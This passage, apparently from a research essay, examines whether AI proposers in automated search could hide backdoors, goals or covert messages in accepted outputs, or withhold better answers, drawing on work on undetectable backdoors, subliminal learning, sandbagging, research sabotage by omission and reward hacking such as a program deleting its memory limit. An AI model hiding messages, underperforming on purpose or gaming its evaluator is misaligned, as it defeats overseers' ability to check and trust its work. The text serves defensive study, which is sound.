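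To detect a goal, the researchers would also have to change the consequences of a choice. Suppose one model stores files with Company A's cloud service in 70% of its passing programs, while other models do so in 30%. The model may have the goal of bringing Company A business, or its training data may have contained more examples of that company's code. The researchers could invent two new storage services that work identically, and decide at random which one the documentation describes as Company A's. Because neither service appears in existing code, a model that only repeats code from its training data should choose each about half the time. A model with the goal of benefiting Company A should choose whichever service the company owns.

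The company's name might still attract a model that has read many favourable things about the company. The researchers could leave the name off both services and mention elsewhere in the project that Company A earns a fee from one of them. If the model kept choosing the service that paid Company A, across many tasks and many ways of describing the arrangement, a goal would explain its choices better than a habit would. The security experiments have varied the model, the task, the instructions and the surrounding code, but not who would gain from a flaw.

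## Whether a passing candidate can carry a hidden function or message

In the proposed test with Company A's storage service, anyone who reads the code can see which service a program uses. A proposer could also hide a function or a message in an accepted candidate where readers and tests both miss it. The tests would never trigger the function, and the message would be encoded in the choice among equally acceptable candidates. Cryptographers and computer scientists have studied hidden functions and messages for decades, mostly with human attackers in mind, and some of the limits they proved hold for any proposer.

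### What a million tests rule out

Suppose a program takes one 64-bit number as input and behaves correctly on every number except one. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A million random tests would find the exception with a probability of 10⁶ / 2⁶⁴, which is about 5 in 10¹⁴. An owner running a million random tests every second would need more than half a million years, on average, to find it.

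Random tests provide evidence about how often a program misbehaves. If a share p of all inputs triggers the bad behaviour, the chance that N random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. With a million tests and a p of 3 in a million, that chance is about 5%. So an owner who sees a million clean results can be fairly confident that p is below 3 in a million.

This guarantee is useful against an accidental fault, at least if customers' inputs resemble the tests, because few customers will ever run into it. But 3 in a million of all 64-bit inputs is still 55 trillion inputs. If one of them is a deliberate trigger, the tests will probably miss it, and anyone who knows it can use it whenever they like.

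Testers can use a candidate's code to guide their choice of inputs. A fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs, can track which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new ones. A reviewer can ask why a sorting program compares its input with a particular number. Both methods work best on code that people can read. They help much less if the candidate is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers at once.

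### What Rice's theorem forbids

Some methods may still find hidden functions, although people sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1951, to argue that none could. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a related argument to show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether all of its outputs are aligned.

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

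Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program ever sends data to an outside server. For any program P that sends nothing, we could write a program Q that runs P and then sends some data. Q sends data only if P finishes, so the detector could tell us whether P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so no such detector can exist.

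*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem rules out an algorithm that settles every case, but that it may still be possible to settle a particular one. An evaluator can therefore accept only the programs it can show to be safe. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are safe and the evaluator can confirm this for 200, the owner loses 700 safe programs but accepts no unsafe ones. The owner can also require the proposer to supply the proof, as Shirobokov and colleagues did in their search for quantum programs.

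The trigger in the 64-bit program is hard to find because trying every input would take too long, not because of Rice's theorem. If the program always finishes, the owner could test all the inputs, but at a billion per second this would take about 585 years.

### Backdoors in trained models

The candidate in a search can also be a trained model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model's accuracy on applications the company has never seen. The model passes, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by slightly changing a few details. The company could sell this service to applicants.

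Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, undetectable backdoors exist in several settings.

| What the bank can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to any applications it likes | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
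| The complete model and its training data | Classifiers trained on random Fourier features, a set of randomly chosen transformations of the data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| The complete model and its training data | Simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random units | It is hard to find a certain kind of pattern planted in random data |

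If the bank can only query the model, it can't find any application on which the backdoored and original models disagree. Even after seeing some of the altered applications, it couldn't produce another one. In the other two settings, the company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs.

Nobody has proved the assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones to protect ordinary communications. The results' narrow scope is a more serious limitation. Backdoors that survive a complete inspection have been proved only for fairly simple models, not for large language models. The result that applies to any classifier hides the backdoor only from someone who can't look inside the classifier. In a search like AlphaEvolve's, where the candidates are readable programs, a reviewer might well notice the extra code.

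A proposer that supplies only training examples has less power than one that supplies the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker's procedure turns labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with as many examples, each correctly marked as containing the trigger or not, can run the same procedure and get such a model too. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

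Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who can set the model's weights or random numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

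An owner can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that no one can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as an adversarial choice among the many functions whose error is below a given level, which closely fits the idea of an accepted set. The defence replaces the attacker's choice with a standard function that would be essentially the same whichever of those functions the attacker had supplied.

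They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. The program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and the owner doesn't know which. Say n is 100 and the owner needs 37 + 25. Instead of asking for this directly, she picks a random number, such as 58, and uses the program three times:

- 37 + 58 = 95
- 25 − 58 = 67 (modulo 100)
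- 95 + 67 = 62 (modulo 100)

The result is correct, since 37 + 25 is 62. Any of the three steps can go wrong, so an attempt fails up to 45% of the time. But if she repeats the procedure with many random numbers, the most common answer will almost certainly be right. She never has to find out whether the program was wrong about 37 + 25 itself.

The same approach works for some models. If the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the owner can get a safe prediction for any input without new training data, and the number of queries she needs doesn't grow with the number of input variables. However, the method loses precision. In the basic version, with 100 variables, the supplied model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs for her predictions to be accurate to within 1 unit. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions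 that includes shallow decision trees.

The owner can check the model's average accuracy with a few random samples, but she has to assume that the true answers have this simple structure. Loan decisions might come close to it, but nobody knows of a comparable structure in the correct answers to open-ended requests for code or advice. The defence is a good reply to the claim that undetectable backdoors can never be beaten, although it isn't yet a practical way to protect language models.

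### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof rules out rare triggers that would make a candidate violate the proven specification. If someone proves that a program sorts every possible list correctly, there is no secret list that it sorts wrongly.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 experiment on a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems was that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack the remaining code.

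In 105.8 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two other bugs. One let a small malicious file crash the program's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proofs had assumed to be correct.

The software that checks a proof can also be at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a short, nonsensical proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean's compiled code and its logical definition gave different results for one text function, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. The kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, was working properly, but the bogus proof used an option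 that also trusts the compiler. Lean lists this among a proof's assumptions on request. Lean's developers finished repairing the fault within five days of the bug report. An evaluator that checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have passed it, so owners also need to check what each proof assumes.

A correct proof, checked by correct software, covers only the properties in the specification. The theorem about compression, by itself, would also hold for a pair of functions that left the file unchanged. According to *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009), a malicious developer can deliver a machine-checked proof and still leak a secret through choices that the specification leaves open. For example, if the specification permits either of two outputs, the program can choose between them based on the secret, and the proof still holds because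 both are allowed. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces this observation to a 1989 result and calls it the "refinement paradox".

Chips have the same weakness. *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (Fern, 2016) studies malicious circuits that never violate a chip's specification, because they change only signals whose behaviour the specification doesn't define. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so its designers always leave some behaviour undefined.

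Specifying everything would be impractical, but an owner can specify what a choice may depend on. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) does this for the timing of a simple processor. Its specification requires the timing to depend only on public information, such as the program and any facts the designers have agreed to reveal, but doesn't fix how many clock cycles each instruction takes. For example, a multiplier may finish early when one of its inputs is zero if the specification lists whether an input is zero as something outsiders may learn.

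They prove that their processor meets this requirement. For programs that keep secrets out of the listed facts, this rules out every leak through cycle-by-cycle timing, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't cover leaks through power consumption or physical tampering. The proof has to compare runs that differ only in their secrets, because a single run with permitted timing can't show what the timing depended on. An evaluator that scores one output at a time would therefore miss such a leak, even if it measured the time perfectly.

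### How much a free choice can say

Suppose the evaluator would accept any of N candidates equally, and the proposer can produce all of them. A reader who sees only the accepted candidate can interpret each one in only one way, so the proposer can choose among at most N messages, or log₂ N bits. Twenty free yes-or-no choices give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidates, so the limit is 20 bits, which is enough to identify one person in a city of a million.

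Large candidates can carry much more hidden information. Trail of Bits reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean. If its author could have written one line in every thousand in two ways, those choices could encode 13,000 bits, or about 1,600 characters of text. There is no reason to think that the proof contains a message, but Lean's checker would have accepted it with or without one. The provability oracle, by contrast, releases a single bit, so its proposer can send at most one.

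A message that has to look normal gets less room. Suppose programmers write a certain line in the usual way 99% of the time and in an unusual way 1% of the time. If the proposer sticks to these frequencies so that its code doesn't stand out, the average information in one choice is

H = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

Twenty such choices would carry 1.6 bits instead of 20. An owner who knows what ordinary code looks like, and has enough of the proposer's output to compare, can therefore limit the length of a hidden message without being able to read it. The limit is weaker where ordinary programmers are evenly divided between two ways of writing something.

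In 1983, long before language models, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a clear example of such a channel, which he called subliminal. In his example, two prisoners may exchange messages only if the warden can read them. They may sign their messages so that the warden can't forge any. In many signature schemes, the signer picks a random number for each signature, so the same message has many valid signatures. Simmons showed that the prisoners could hide a second message in the choice of signature. The warden reads an innocent message and confirms that its signature is valid, while the other prisoner recovers the hidden message from the signature.

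The signature check works as intended here, since it is only meant to establish who signed the message. With a 256-bit random number, each signature could carry up to 256 hidden bits. The hidden channel in Pfau and Irving's exploitable search problem is more general, because the free choice can be anything about an AI's answer.

A hidden message also needs a reader who knows how to interpret it. The prisoners agree on their method in advance. If a model arranged the lines of a program according to a code that nobody else knew, the arrangement would have no effect on anyone. Possible readers include a person working with the model, another AI system, or a later copy of the same model. A hidden function needs a trigger instead of a reader. The trigger could be an accomplice or an ordinary event, such as a missing entry in a list.

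### Training data that passes on a preference

When the accepted candidate is training data, the model trained on it can pick up a hidden message. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered an effect of this kind in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment. The original researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training.

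A filter for references to owls is a reasonable evaluator, and the number sequences passed it. Cloud and colleagues also trained teacher models to be broadly misaligned, and these transmitted their misalignment through numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect would persist when the data had a fixed meaning. Their teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave the teacher 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, told it that its views on the content were irrelevant, and asked it to paraphrase each sentence faithfully. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed traces of the animal. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases and then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

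In a harsher version, the teacher had to paraphrase sentences that attacked its favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often its students chose that animal than did students whose teacher had no preference.

| Teacher's favourite | Sentences about other things | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
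| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

A student could learn a preference for dolphins from thousands of sentences that insulted them. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect, which suggests that the preference came from the original teacher's wording. The evidence is fairly narrow, because only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, the researchers tested a single model, and no human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful.

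Hadley and Gultepe (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that instructing a teacher model to love owls slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way that depends on accidental connections among its weights. A student with the same weights has the same connections, so learning to write those numbers also moves it towards loving owls. To test this explanation, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the preference. They don't regard this as proof that accidental connections are the only cause.

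If this account is right, a student with different weights should usually not pick up the signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) finds that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although traits can cross between models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect that transfers between different base models and is stronger when the prompts leave more room for different answers.

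An owner who has a copy of the teacher's underlying model can sometimes read the signal. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that would make that model most likely to produce the suspicious data, which in theory is the teacher's real instruction. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, their method found a readable instruction that named the right animal, compared with 7 for the best earlier method.

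Removing the signal is harder. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's preference for an animal, then filtered out the pieces with the highest estimates. In one model, this worked well when the preference was for dogs and less well when it was for elephants. Much of the signal seems to be in a small share of the individual numbers, scattered over many sequences, so discarding whole sequences was generally less effective than ignoring individual numbers.

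### Hidden behaviour that nobody planned

Hidden functions often occur by accident. The vulnerable programs in the study by Wu and colleagues passed their functional tests but behaved dangerously on inputs the tests didn't cover. The error in the Lean runtime affected every version of Lean 4 released before the fuzzing experiment.

In subliminal learning experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher models preferences but didn't instruct them to put those preferences into numbers or paraphrases. A preference can transfer if the teacher merely tends to write slightly differently, and Hadley and Gultepe warn that this could happen by accident. A company that trains a new model on text from an older copy could pass on a habit without knowing that the older copy had it.

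In the experiments on backdoors and subliminal learning, people chose the trigger or the trait. The experiments show what a candidate can carry, but they don't show what a proposer would put there unprompted, and these results aren't evidence that a model has hidden something to serve a goal of its own. A lack of known cases wouldn't be very reassuring, though, because inspectors couldn't tell a model with an undetectable backdoor from a clean one.

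An owner could learn more by borrowing the comparison that Lau and colleagues use for processors. She could give the proposer the same tasks many times, tell it an irrelevant fact in half of the runs, and check whether the accepted candidates differ between the two halves. A consistent difference would show that the fact had influenced the proposer's choices. She might need thousands of candidates to detect it, and she would still have to work out whether it was a message or a side effect like the owl-loving teacher's numbers.

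## Whether the evaluator can tell that better candidates were held back

Somebody might find a hidden function or message by examining the accepted candidate, but they can't examine a candidate that the proposer never offers. If a model could write a sorting program that takes 1 millisecond but only offers programs that take 2 milliseconds or more, the evaluator will time those programs correctly and keep the fastest.

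The best score in a search is therefore only a lower bound on what the proposer could do:

best score seen ≤ best score the proposer could reach ≤ best score possible

If the evaluator is accurate, a high score proves that the model can write a good program, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't. Suppose the best sorting time falls from 5 milliseconds to 3, then to 2, and never improves again. Perhaps no program can sort the lists any faster, or perhaps faster programs exist but the model can't write them. The model might also be able to write them but withhold them, which is strategic underperformance. Even a good evaluator would give the same scores in all three cases, because it computes them from the candidates it receives. The owner needs other information to determine which explanation is correct.

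### An optimum of 100 and a score of 80

Suppose mathematicians have proved that the best possible score on a problem is 100. Proposer P reaches 80 and stops, while proposer Q reaches 90 under the same evaluator.

| What the owner learns | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| P stopped at 80 | P can reach at least 80 | Whether anything better exists |
| The optimum is 100 | Better candidates exist | Whether any proposer can find them |
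| Q reached 90 | At least one proposer can find a candidate worth 90 | Whether P could, and whether Q could do better |
| P made 1,000 independent attempts | P probably offers something above 80 less than 0.3% of the time | Whether P can't do better or won't |

The 10 points between P and Q don't measure how much P is holding back. Q may run on a more capable model, or it may have had better instructions or more attempts. Even if both run on the same model, which can therefore write a candidate worth 90, P's instructions may have kept P from writing one. Q could also be withholding better candidates, worth anything up to 100.

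If Q had also stopped at 80, the owner might have concluded that present methods can't go much further. But proposers often share weaknesses, as with the 14 models whose 42 DNS resolvers all lacked the same security check.

Knowing the number of attempts helps the evaluator rule out a search that was too short. (The threshold in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's theorem also depends on this number.) If one in 500 of P's candidates would beat 80, ten attempts would miss them all 98% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would miss them all about 14% of the time. But the evaluator can't use the count to tell a weak proposer from one that withholds better candidates, because either could make a million attempts without offering anything above 80.

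### Proofs that nothing better exists

The Heilbronn problem asks where to put n points in a square of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. In *From Global Optimization to Exact Coordinates*, Sudermann-Merx (2026) recounts how Comellas and Yebra used a randomised search in 2002 to find the best arrangements then known for many values of n. Other mathematicians proved that the seven-point arrangement was optimal in 2011, and the eight-point one in 2022. Both arrangements were already optimal when they were found, but before the proofs nobody could be sure that further searching would not find better ones.

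A limit also has to be close to the true optimum to be useful. Roth observed in 1951 that the smallest triangle's area can't exceed 1/(n − 2), because n points always span at least n − 2 non-overlapping triangles with a total area of at most 1. For eight points, this limit is 1/6, or about 0.167, while the true optimum is (√13 − 1)/36, or about 0.072. Someone who knew only Roth's limit might suspect that the 2002 search had missed more than half of the achievable area, although no better arrangement exists.

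Few exact limits are known. Sudermann-Merx's method confirms the 2002 arrangements for nine and ten points only within the solver's numerical tolerances, which is not a proof. For points in a triangle instead of a square, Sudermann-Merx's *Heilbronn's Problem in the Unit Triangle* (2026) certifies optimal arrangements only up to eight points, while AI search systems compete on a version with eleven.

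Searching for good candidates doesn't normally establish a limit on how good a candidate can be. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describes it as a tool for finding examples, not for proving bounds that hold for every possible example.

### A second proposer without a language model

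Given a problem as a set of equations and inequalities, a global optimisation solver looks for good solutions and also calculates a limit that no solution can exceed. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, ran two standard solvers on problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. One problem is to fit 32 circles of any size into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.93794, and the solvers reached 2.93957.

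So AlphaEvolve's result was not the best possible, but this is not evidence that its models withheld anything. The new result may not be optimal either. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) note in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* that optimality proofs for this kind of packing exist only in trivial cases.

A solver still makes a good second proposer, because it shares no learned habits with a language model and has no incentive to hold back better candidates. However, someone must be able to write the problem as equations, which is impractical for most programming tasks and for advice. The higher score must also be checked, because solvers allow tiny violations of the constraints and their solutions tend to exploit these to score higher. Berthold and colleagues therefore tightened the constraints and rechecked every solution with zero tolerance.

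### Ordinary reasons for a disappointing score

Recent comparisons of search methods suggest that a search can easily fall short even when no candidates are held back. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve against two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Plain sampling repeatedly asks a model for a complete program, always from scratch, and keeps the best. Conditioned sampling asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

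Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn problem in a triangle (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

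ShinkaEvolve's 402 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593, could raise the suspicion that better candidates were held back. The gap could also arise because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Guidance can matter a lot. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its own published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

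The uncertainty inequality shows why agreement between proposers is not reliable evidence of an optimum. Four methods stopped at 0.3521, which made it look like the best possible score, but the evaluator's definition of an acceptable answer had limited them. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods they ran improved to 0.3482.

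This does not show that simple methods are generally better. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the two simple methods do worse than AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on the three domains it examines.

The amount of computing also affects these comparisons. Evolutionary systems put earlier programs into the prompt, so each attempt uses about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as a fresh one. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary systems with plain sampling on five tasks, using the same model and the same number of tokens. Evolution was ahead by at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%.

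The Heilbronn result shows that the best score can level off even when the model is able to find better arrangements. The last doubling of the number of plain samples raised the best score by only 1.4%, but the same model did at least 23% better at the same cost when it could build on earlier programs instead of writing a fresh one each time.

Luck also affects how good the candidates are. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of one system, EvoX, averaged 0.0296 on the Heilbronn problem, while the best of 40 runs reached 0.0352. An owner who ran it once would typically have ended up 16% below that best result and could not have seen the gap from the scores.

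A faulty evaluator can create unwarranted suspicion that better candidates were held back. In the token comparison, one evolutionary system scored five times as high as plain sampling at scheduling database transactions. Its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the evaluator accepted it. After the researchers excluded such programs, the advantage fell to 2%. Anyone who trusted the original score would have thought that plain sampling achieved only a fifth of the score the model could reach.

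Georgiev and colleagues describe a case that looks more like withholding. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. In a plane of q² points, AlphaEvolve without hints found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the researchers told it that a set could leave out about q√q points, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually matched the known construction. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q√q is about a million.

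A model that had been holding back might behave this way once it learned that its owner knew of something better. But an honest mathematician would also benefit from the hint, because knowing that a target is achievable makes it easier to abandon approaches that can't reach it.

None of these studies looked for withholding, so they can't establish how common it is, but they do show that a disappointing score is weak evidence of it. Suppose that 1% of proposers withhold candidates and always stop early, and that half of the others also stop early for ordinary reasons. Of 1,000 proposers, 505 would stop early, and only 10 of them would be withholding candidates. Seeing a proposer stop early would therefore raise the owner's estimate of the probability of withholding from 1% to about 2%.

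### Models that underperform on purpose

An owner who suspects withholding could try to train the proposer to do better. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* proposes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and not wildly superhuman, and if people can check the result. Sandbagging means strategic underperformance. One objection is that researchers usually call a model capable of a task if a little training gets it to do the task, which would make the hypothesis true by definition.

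It is similarly hard to say whether proposer P was already "capable" of better candidates before training. If training raised its score from 80 to 90, P might have been withholding better candidates, or it might have learned to write them during training. A jump after a handful of examples would suggest that P already had the ability, but after many thousands of examples, the owner could hardly tell which had happened.

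*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform could resist some reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, and that simple forms of this behaviour were detectable. But in the first phase of the exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, investigators who had to tell deliberate underperformers from ordinary models got only one answer in five right. Researchers trained the underperforming models in both studies, so the results show what a model can do but not how often one would do it unprompted.

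### Advice that leaves something out

When an AI gives advice, people disagree even about what counts as holding back. Pfau and Irving describe an AI adviser that never mentions what the researchers it advises have overlooked, yet still earns a high reward. They therefore distinguish its behaviour from sandbagging, which usually means doing badly on a well-defined reward.

The commenter who called it underperformance had a direct comparison in mind. Suppose reviewers see two answers side by side, and only one points out that the control group is contaminated. If they can recognise the problem, they will prefer that answer, and the owner can build such comparisons into the reward. If they see only the incomplete answer, they might give it 9 out of 10 because they don't know what is missing. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes omissions as the hardest kind of sabotage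 to catch for this reason.

The comparison works only if somebody supplies the fuller answer. If the same model writes both answers and omits the contamination from both, the reviewers have no better answer to choose and are in the same position as the owner who sees P stop at 80.

The reply in defence of the post described two situations where a comparison could fail even if someone supplied the fuller answer. In one, the AI can easily find a harmful course of action, but an argument that would let people recognise the harm is hard to produce. A true warning might then look no better to reviewers than a false one, so the AI would lose nothing by leaving the true one out.

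The harm also builds up over many steps. Suppose that every week the AI recommends one of two equally informative experiments, and only one of them would test a doubtful assumption. Reviewers who compared the two would call it a tie each time, so the AI could protect the assumption by always recommending the other experiment, and reviewers would never judge its choice to be the worse one.

The commenter accepted that research sabotage may sometimes differ from underperformance, but said that the post's own example does not. This seems right for the example as Pfau and Irving word it, since researchers can usually recognise an oversight once someone explains it. Even the weekly experiments are tied only because the reviewers judge one week at a time. If they compared two ten-week plans, they would presumably prefer the one that tests the assumption, so leaving out the test would lower the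 AI's score.

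## Whether the remaining freedom can be scored, narrowed or randomised

Judging ten-week plans instead of single experiments adds a property to the score that reviewers had been missing. The owner of a search can add any other unscored property once someone notices it. She can also leave the score unchanged and give the proposer fewer options, make it choose among them at random, or change the proposer.

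### Scoring more properties

New tests are often easy to add once someone has seen a bad candidate. Cheng and colleagues searched for ways to spread an AI model's "experts", the sub-networks that handle different inputs, evenly across graphics processors. The search achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert, which closed only that loophole.

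A second model can look for problems that nobody has written a test for. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe Vesper, a search system that uses one. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring function. Programs that it flags can't become parents of later ones. They tested it on packing 26 circles into a square, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. The table shows averages over two runs, except for the best scores.

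| Model that wrote the programs | Inspector | Programs written | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without the inspector, the stronger model's highest raw score was above 10 billion. After the researchers discarded every score above 3, the uninspected runs did as well as the inspected ones. On this problem, a one-line rule worked as well as a second model, without using tokens that could have produced more programs. An inspector would be more useful on a problem where nobody knows which scores are impossible. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need inspection more, but two models on one problem are weak evidence for a trend.

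Vesper's inspector looks for evaluator exploitation, so a program that wastes memory or has a security hole can pass. An owner could have an inspector check for security holes instead. Suppose 72% of working programs are vulnerable, as in Wu and colleagues' tests, and the inspector catches 70% of those, the rate at which Sun and colleagues' agents recognised flaws in their own code. Of 1,000 working programs, 280 secure ones and 216 vulnerable ones would pass, even with no false alarms. About 44% of the accepted programs would be vulnerable, and the owner would have discarded about half of her working candidates.

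### Narrowing the choice

Some search systems let the model rewrite a whole file, while others only accept small edits to marked parts of it. Cheng and colleagues observed that whole-file rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot. In a search for ways to place AI models on graphics processors, a rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, then caught the resulting error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In another search, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses a route for sending data between clouds. When it could rewrite everything, it left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

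If the memory limit is outside the editable part, the proposer can't delete it, and the evaluator doesn't have to check whether it's still there. Small edits reduce variety, though, because they keep each program close to its parent. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more structural change. Limiting the proposer to small edits also doesn't remove a flaw that the parent already has, and may help preserve it, since most of the parent's code survives.

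Requiring a standard form removes choices after the proposer has made them. For example, a tool can rename a program's variables v1, v2 and so on in order of appearance, so their names can't carry a message, and an automatic formatter can do the same for spacing. Neither tool changes the algorithm or whether the program checks a user's input for a second command.

An owner can also ask for something that has only one right answer. A list of whole numbers has only one sorted order, so asking for the sorted list leaves the proposer no choice, while asking for a sorting program leaves it many. But an owner who asks for sorted lists has to make a new request for each one. Limiting the provability oracle's answer to one bit makes it less useful in a similar way.

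A more general method from theoretical computer science uses a hash function to turn each answer into k random-looking bits. The owner accepts only answers whose bits are all zero, so each extra bit halves the number of acceptable answers. She raises k until the reward starts to drop, and the value of k at that point measures how many equally good answers there were.

*Unexploitable search* rejects this method because nobody knows an efficient way to find such answers when k is large. A proposer needs about 1,000 attempts to find an acceptable answer with 10 bits, but would never find one by trial and error with 1,000 bits. A few hundred lines of code can easily contain thousands of bits of freedom in their spacing, comments and names.

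*Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda at Pfau and Irving's institute, UK AISI, also points out that a model could choose the answer it wants and reword it until the hash fits. The restriction would then remove harmless freedom and leave the harmful freedom intact. The agenda also warns that a model could underperform to mislead the owner about how far to restrict it. If it deliberately did worse at k = 5, she might stop there even though it could have met a much stricter condition.

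### A game that rewards unpredictability

If a proposer chooses at random among good answers, its choices can't consistently serve a hidden aim, even if nobody knows what that aim is. Goldwasser and colleagues' defence against backdoors uses randomness for a similar reason.

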